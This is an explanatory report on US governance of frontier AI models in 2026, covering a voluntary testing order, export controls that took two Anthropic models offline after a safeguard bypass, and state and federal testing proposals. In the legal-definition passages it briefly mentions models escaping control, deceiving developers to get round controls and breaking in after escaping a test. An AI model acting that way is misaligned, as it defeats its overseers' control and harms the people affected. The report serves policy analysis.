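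The benchmark is a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. Agencies must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

Unlike the EU's compute threshold, this one measures ability directly. But a developer cannot work out its model's score on a secret test, so it has to ask the government whether the model is covered. The definition is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it by agreement.

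The framework lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- choose those partners together with the government

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. A developer that planned to give partners a model on 31 March could give the government access from 1 March. The order does not specify how long partners should then have the model before the public does. This early access is meant to help defenders. Another part of the order seeks to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to such models where appropriate. A bank with early access could find and repair flaws in its systems before criminals had the same tool.

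Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had invited leading AI executives to a signing ceremony for an earlier version in late May, then abruptly postponed it. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order's 30 days are close to the testing time that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most risks.

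Accounts differ on whether the May draft would have made testing mandatory. Comparisons with the signed order suggest it would not have. Lennett calls the two texts nearly identical, and BGR identifies only two notable differences, the shorter access period and a consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. A change from mandatory to voluntary testing would have been a larger difference than either.

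### What a developer may refuse

The order requires nothing of developers. A developer can decline to ask whether its model is covered, refuse access, offer five days instead of 30, or choose its early customers on its own, all without penalty under the order. But a developer that refuses won't learn what the NSA's testers would have found, and may discover a dangerous ability only after the public has the model.

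The greater risk lies outside the framework, because section 3(c) limits only its own section and section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. The government used one of these powers, export control, to take two Anthropic models offline in the same month. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. If officials treated the review as compulsory, a developer could not sue them for breaching section 3(c) and would have to argue that they had broken some other law.

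### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 soon showed how the government might use the arrangement. On 26 June the company launched the model to about 20 partners approved by Washington (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). It had limited the launch at the administration's request. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (cited in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

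OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the partners received it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, describes it as the first advanced US model cleared for release through a government access process.

Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, summed up the sceptical view: "So much for voluntary review." Much of the record supports this view. Under the order, developers and officials choose partners together, but Altman described officials approving them. The framework was not due until August, so OpenAI accepted limits under a procedure that agencies were still designing. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may also find it hard to treat such a request as optional, even if nobody mentions a penalty.

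But there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, or of what they would have done if it had refused. The company also had its own reasons for caution, since it rated the model High for cyber risk. An informal request was enough to delay a major release by about two weeks, but it is unclear whether the government could have forced a longer delay on a company willing to resist.

Developers do refuse testing by some governments. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that both companies might keep new models from the UK's AISI, and that Anthropic had declined an AISI test for the second time in a month. OpenAI nevertheless gave AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Neither company is based in Britain, so the British government has less influence over them than the US government has.

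### The case for keeping it voluntary

The White House bases its case on innovation. In the order, it attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the administration's refusal to burden it with regulation. If permits were required, developers would also have to wait for an agency's decision before every launch, and the queue could be long if the agency were small.

Another argument against compulsory testing is that it could make the tests worse. Developers already hand over models without safeguards and let officials test them in secret. If the law compelled them, some might supply only what it required and have lawyers manage every conversation. NIST says it drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI, which is harder with a statute. A licence would also need a pass mark, which is hard to set because a clean test result proves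 little.

These are good reasons not to require a permit for every model, but they do not justify an informal approval process that a company feels unable to refuse. The order gives a developer in OpenAI's position no right to reasons or a hearing, both of which the EU's rules provide. A voluntary scheme would be easier to defend if the government published its procedure, made its requests in writing, with reasons, and confirmed that refusal would not affect its other dealings with the company. Bills in Congress would instead make testing compulsory.

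### What the government has published

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It had still not released the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) also describes criticism from the nonprofit Protect Democracy.

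*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government has not disclosed the benchmark's metrics. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the benchmark is in use or how capable a model must be to count as covered. The government has good reason to keep the questions secret, because developers could train their models on published ones. But it could still disclose how it requests access, selects partners and ends a review.

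CAISI has also become less open. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause outlasted the order's deadline. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press article of 8 November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why.

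The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders would struggle to tell which was happening without published reports.

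One recent test from the centre's partnerships became public on 28 October, when Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its 600 questions concern methods that people can use for good or harm, such as ways of synthesising a substance. Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67 per cent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

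The models' high rate of answering is more worrying than their accuracy. Even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered, and it was no more likely to refuse when it rated the risk high and the benefit low. This suggests a weakness in the safeguards, though an answer to an ambiguous question does not prove that a novice could make a weapon. DualChem is a general benchmark that a company published, and it does not replace the government's reports on particular models.

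Since September the administration has relied more on companies to check themselves. On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed the non-binding White House Accord on Super Intelligence (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Under it, developers of the most advanced models promise to adopt internal controls, stress-test their systems and hire independent evaluators (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

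## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

The US government can also compel a developer, as it did after the executive order of 2 June. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released that week. The department had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the public version did not return until 1 July.

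### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing, to help them repair their own systems. Fable 5 was for the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, screen for requests that look like hacking and pass them to a less capable model.

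US officials had seen Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic wrote that the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had helped to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the news site Axios cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval.

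The events that led to the order began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also voiced concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

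Senior officials met at the White House on Friday morning. One told Axios that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof" (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). Axios' source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three calls that the bypass was narrow, and the company left the models running.

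The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The 90 minutes that some accounts describe as the time allowed for obeying the order had ended almost three hours before the letter arrived.

### How one letter can bind one company

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally sets these controls through public rules that apply to everyone who sells the listed item. It can also, without public consultation, send a company a private "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular product. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to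 China.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required an "individually-validated license" for any export or transfer of the two models "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could apply through the department's ordinary online portal, but supplying the models without a licence would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties". A competitor with a similar model received no such letter and could keep selling it.

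US law can treat a disclosure made inside the country as an export. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in a San Francisco office, the disclosure counts as a "deemed export" to Canada, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents, but it covered many of Anthropic's staff.

Lutnick relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.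 Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using a country-specific rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model is an export. Fable 5's users receive answers, while the model's weights stay on the server. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

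Rozenshtein, who thought the order had at least a plausible legal basis, distinguishes between the models' weights and their answers. The weights are clearly technology, but ordinary users never receive them. Some answers may also count as technology, because the regulations define it as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a cyber weapon could fit that definition. This is the government's better argument, but it supports controlling only dangerous answers. To justify barring a foreigner from asking Fable 5 for help with a tax form, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

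Commerce could also argue that access gradually gives away the model itself, since a foreign laboratory can ask millions of questions and train its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled programs, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who studies US AI law, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

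### Why Americans lost the models too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A website can estimate a visitor's location from their internet address, but blocking foreign addresses would not have been enough, because the order also barred foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French student in Chicago.

Business customers posed a harder problem. Many had connected their own software to the models through an API, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a foreign employee or contractor could be using a model through that software. Anthropic might know that an account belonged to an insurance company in Texas without knowing who there had typed a question. Switching the models off was the only safe course because a mistake carried criminal penalties and Anthropic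 had no time to build a way to check who was using them.

The letter formally restricted who could have the models, but its licence requirement had nearly the same effect as a recall, which officials had asked for by telephone that afternoon. No US statute lets an agency recall an AI model.

### The partial reopening and the return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity specialists asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later reported over 120 signatures. The talks had stalled by Tuesday.

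On Friday 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again without a licence. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it could return first because the government had a list of who would use it, and exempting foreign employees removed the need to check users' nationality. A list could not help with Fable 5, which was open to anyone.

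Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Vetted partners |
| 12 June (evening) | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | The approved US organisations, with more partners under discussion |

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners, even though no one needed a licence for the model by then.

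Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, the government's researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Other officials had found the earlier safeguards too weak to leave in service.

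Anthropic also committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter of 30 June as described in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). In its own announcement, the company said it would also give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The exact terms are not public.

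Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, objects that Commerce's letter contains no criteria for reinstating the controls and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### The case for the order

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the fullest public defence of the order. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who called the controls "a last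 resort after begging them for hours".

If the officials were right about the danger, criminals could have used Fable 5 against banks or hospitals that weekend, and a formal procedure lasting weeks would have been useless. A mistaken shutdown also does less lasting harm than a mistaken delay, because a company can switch a hosted model back on, but nobody can recover stolen medical records. Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint, and the order stopped both models within five hours of its arrival. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which is a good objection to controls on software people have already downloaded, but not to this order.

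*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which may have been a further reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

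This suspicion fits the military-intelligence rule in the letter much better than Amazon's discovery does. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use. But Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the White House never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company. If the suspicion was a reason for the order, Anthropic had no chance to answer it.

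### The case against it

Anthropic's main reply was that the bypass gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. The less capable models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. On this evidence, a Chinese model could already give China's armed forces anything the order kept from them. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

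The government could answer that a small gap may signal larger ones. Fable 5's safeguards restricted a model with abilities that other models lacked, and an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. This is a fair reason to examine the safeguards more closely, but a weaker reason to shut the model down that night, because Anthropic says nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

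There was also no agreed scale for deciding how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale measures how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. A company that sells models has an interest in a lenient scale, but officials could use the same criteria to explain their own decisions. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two.

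Commerce could have taken milder measures, such as limiting the licence requirement to the countries it was concerned about or setting a deadline of several days for a new classifier. Sacks responds that Anthropic had the chance to make a repair and declined. But ninety minutes is not long enough to train and test a new classifier, so in practice Anthropic had to choose that afternoon between withdrawing the models and defying the government.

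### Reasons, hearings and courts

Anthropic objected more to the procedure than to the power itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of models' most serious risks two days before the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

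Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but didn't explain how the models created it. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence. The company was able to present its case in the calls, but it was arguing with the officials who wanted the models taken offline and had no written findings to contest. The EU's rules would normally have given it at least ten working days to respond or, in an emergency, a prompt hearing afterwards.

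Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler denied that a telephone call had prompted the decision and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to CAISI.

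Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the letter. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology, and whether it had held other companies' models to the same standard.

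No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The 2018 Act would also have limited Legion's case, because it exempts export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger has to rely on narrower grounds, such as a breach of the Constitution or a plain lack of authority.

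The Pentagon separately labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the resulting dispute shows that judges will examine a national-security measure but may take months and disagree with each other. In August one judge called the measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September, in a related case under a different rule, a divided appeals court upheld the exclusion of Anthropic's models, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. An 18-day shutdown can easily end before a court rules.

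The power remains just as useful as a threat despite the legal doubts. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer suggests that a developer that stays outside the voluntary framework of 2 June may still face a licensing requirement.

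### Customers and governments abroad

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Users outside the United States lost access because of a decision their own governments had no part in. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026). It could do little else, because the AI Act lets it take a model off the European market but not make a provider keep one there.

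The loss was most serious for organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss set back the cyber capabilities of US allies. The second letter then favoured American organisations, so a US power company on the list could resume using Mythos 5 to find flaws while a foreign one with the same equipment still had to wait.

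The order also undercut the administration's own trade policy. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) explains that a federal programme has promoted packages of American chips, models and software to allies since July 2025. A foreign ministry that buys such a package now has to consider that the US government could cut off the model overnight with a letter to the supplier. The ministry would not be a party to the letter and might be no better placed to challenge it than Legion was.

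Customers can reduce the damage by having a second model ready. Greenberg Traurig cautions that a replacement may need fresh testing and may not meet promises a company has made to its own clients, so switching can take longer than the code change itself. Commerce does not have to warn customers before it acts, so Spencer Fane advises them to require prompt notice in their contracts with AI suppliers. Such a clause would have given Anthropic's customers at most a few hours' notice on 12 June.

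## US legislation: state laws and proposals for compulsory federal testing

The Commerce Department relied on export-control law in June 2026 because no US statute lets an agency take an unsafe AI model off the market. State legislators have been trying to regulate the release of the most capable models since 2024. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to publish safety plans and test summaries, but both states leave the release decision to the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and two senators have proposed compulsory federal testing, but Congress has enacted none of their proposals.

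### California's vetoed bill of 2024

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

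A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. A company that had published its weights would have had to shut down the model on its own servers, but not copies on other people's computers. Under the bill, developers would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, though the attorney general could have asked a court to order one.

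Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. He argued in his veto message that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

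Newsom's point about size has some merit, since compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. His point about where a model is used is weaker, because someone who wants help with a weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold, so the threshold alone can't have been why he vetoed the earlier bill. The new law left out the shutdown requirement, compulsory outside audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

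### What California and New York require

That law is SB 53, also by Wiener. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows it closely.

Both laws apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text would qualify, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the fictional Heron, at 4.8 × 10^25, would not. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

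| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report on a new model | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
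| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition only covers cases where the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

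The framework covers how the company sets its danger thresholds, decides whether to release a model, uses outside evaluators and protects model weights. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while the current New York text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The New York wording should make it harder to comply by writing only a page of general principles.

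Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can publish the report when they release the model, and they don't have to show it to a regulator first.

Neither law lists tests that a model must undergo or sets a pass mark. The duty to test comes mainly from a large developer's own framework, because the developer can be fined for breaking it. A company that promises to test whether every new model could help with biological weapons breaks the law if it skips the test, but a breach is much harder to prove if the company promised only "appropriate" evaluation.

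The state laws are clearer than the EU AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of such use and send the state a summary, normally every three months. They cannot avoid this duty by arguing that the model was never put on the market, as a provider might under the AI Act.

The rules require developers to report only four kinds of incident: access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably fall outside the first three, since nobody is known to have been hurt, so the company would have had to report it only if the model had also deceived OpenAI in this way. Under the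 EU's Code of Practice, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable by itself.

### No approval and no withdrawal

New York has one rule that resembles a licence. From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the supervising office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not the safety of its models. The office, part of the Department of Financial Services, has no stated power to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of any large developer's revenue.

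The office can add reporting requirements, for example by making companies send it their frameworks. Neither state's law expressly lets anyone delay a release, restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The clauses on civil penalties mention only large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish the basic facts and report incidents but would not face those fines if it failed to.

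A strict framework can still prevent a release. If a company's framework promises not to release any model that gives a novice usable instructions for a biological weapon, and its newest model does so in tests, releasing that model would break the law. The company could, however, publish a weaker framework first, as long as it explained the change within 30 days and did not mislead anyone about the risk.

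### The ban that New York dropped

The New York legislature originally passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court for an injunction.

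The bill would have let a company release a model without prior approval, but if the company's own tests had shown that the model was too dangerous, the attorney general could have asked a judge to order it offline. The bill also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. Its incident rules covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, so they might well have covered a break-in by a model that had escaped from a test.

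Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. She signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

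The amendment replaced the original rules with text based on California's. It removed the ban on unreasonably risky models and the injunction clause, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates Hochul's signature of the amendment to 27 March 2026. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after becoming law. The ban therefore seems to have been formally in force for eight days, until the amendment moved the act's start date to January 2027.

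Hochul had a point about specificity. Courts can judge whether drivers and doctors acted reasonably because they can draw on long experience and settled professional standards. AI has neither, and even METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a model had crossed one of Anthropic's own thresholds. Legislators could have kept the ban and told the new office to define the tests. They chose disclosure instead and gave up the only clause in the bill that could have withdrawn a dangerous model from use.

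### Enforcement so far

New York cannot enforce its law until January 2027. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and no fine had become public by early December 2026.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with its hacking abilities. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. If the dispute had gone to court, the court would have had to interpret a framework that OpenAI had written and could change.

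California's first annual reports on safety incidents and on disclosures by employees are due from 1 January 2027. They will contain only anonymised totals, so the public may learn how many incidents developers reported but not which models were involved.

### Three proposals for compulsory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories and can test in secret. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, compared with $1,000 a day for failing to file in New York.

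The bill makes participation a condition of release, but a developer that cooperated fully could still launch a model that did badly, and would receive a report on its risks. Within about a year, the department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which might include a power to reject models.

OpenAI published its proposal in June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's. It would make an evaluation by CAISI compulsory before release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI could not block a model, and the company could launch after a deadline even if the process was unfinished. The deadline would protect developers from waiting indefinitely, but CAISI is small, so it might often run out of time before its testers had learned much. Even without the power to block a release, officials could respond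 to a bad result by warning banks and hospitals or putting pressure on the company.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wanted compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would be based on a company's worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only if the company earned more than $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

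On 30 November, Amodei (2026) extended the plan from releases to training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models. Government agencies or licensed private testers would do the testing, and the government could block a release or an internal training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this "something close to a license to train".

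| Proposal | Who tests | If the model does badly | Who may stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Department of Energy | The developer gets a report but can still release | Nobody, if the developer takes part |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI | The developer can still release | Nobody |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Government agencies or licensed private testers | The government may block the release or the training | The government |

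Amodei wants this power to be exercised through a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. His company's experience in June gave him good reason to ask for this. He prefers thresholds based on capability to a cap on computing power. Under a capability threshold, a company could continue once its safeguards were adequate for its model's abilities, so it would gain from making the model safer.

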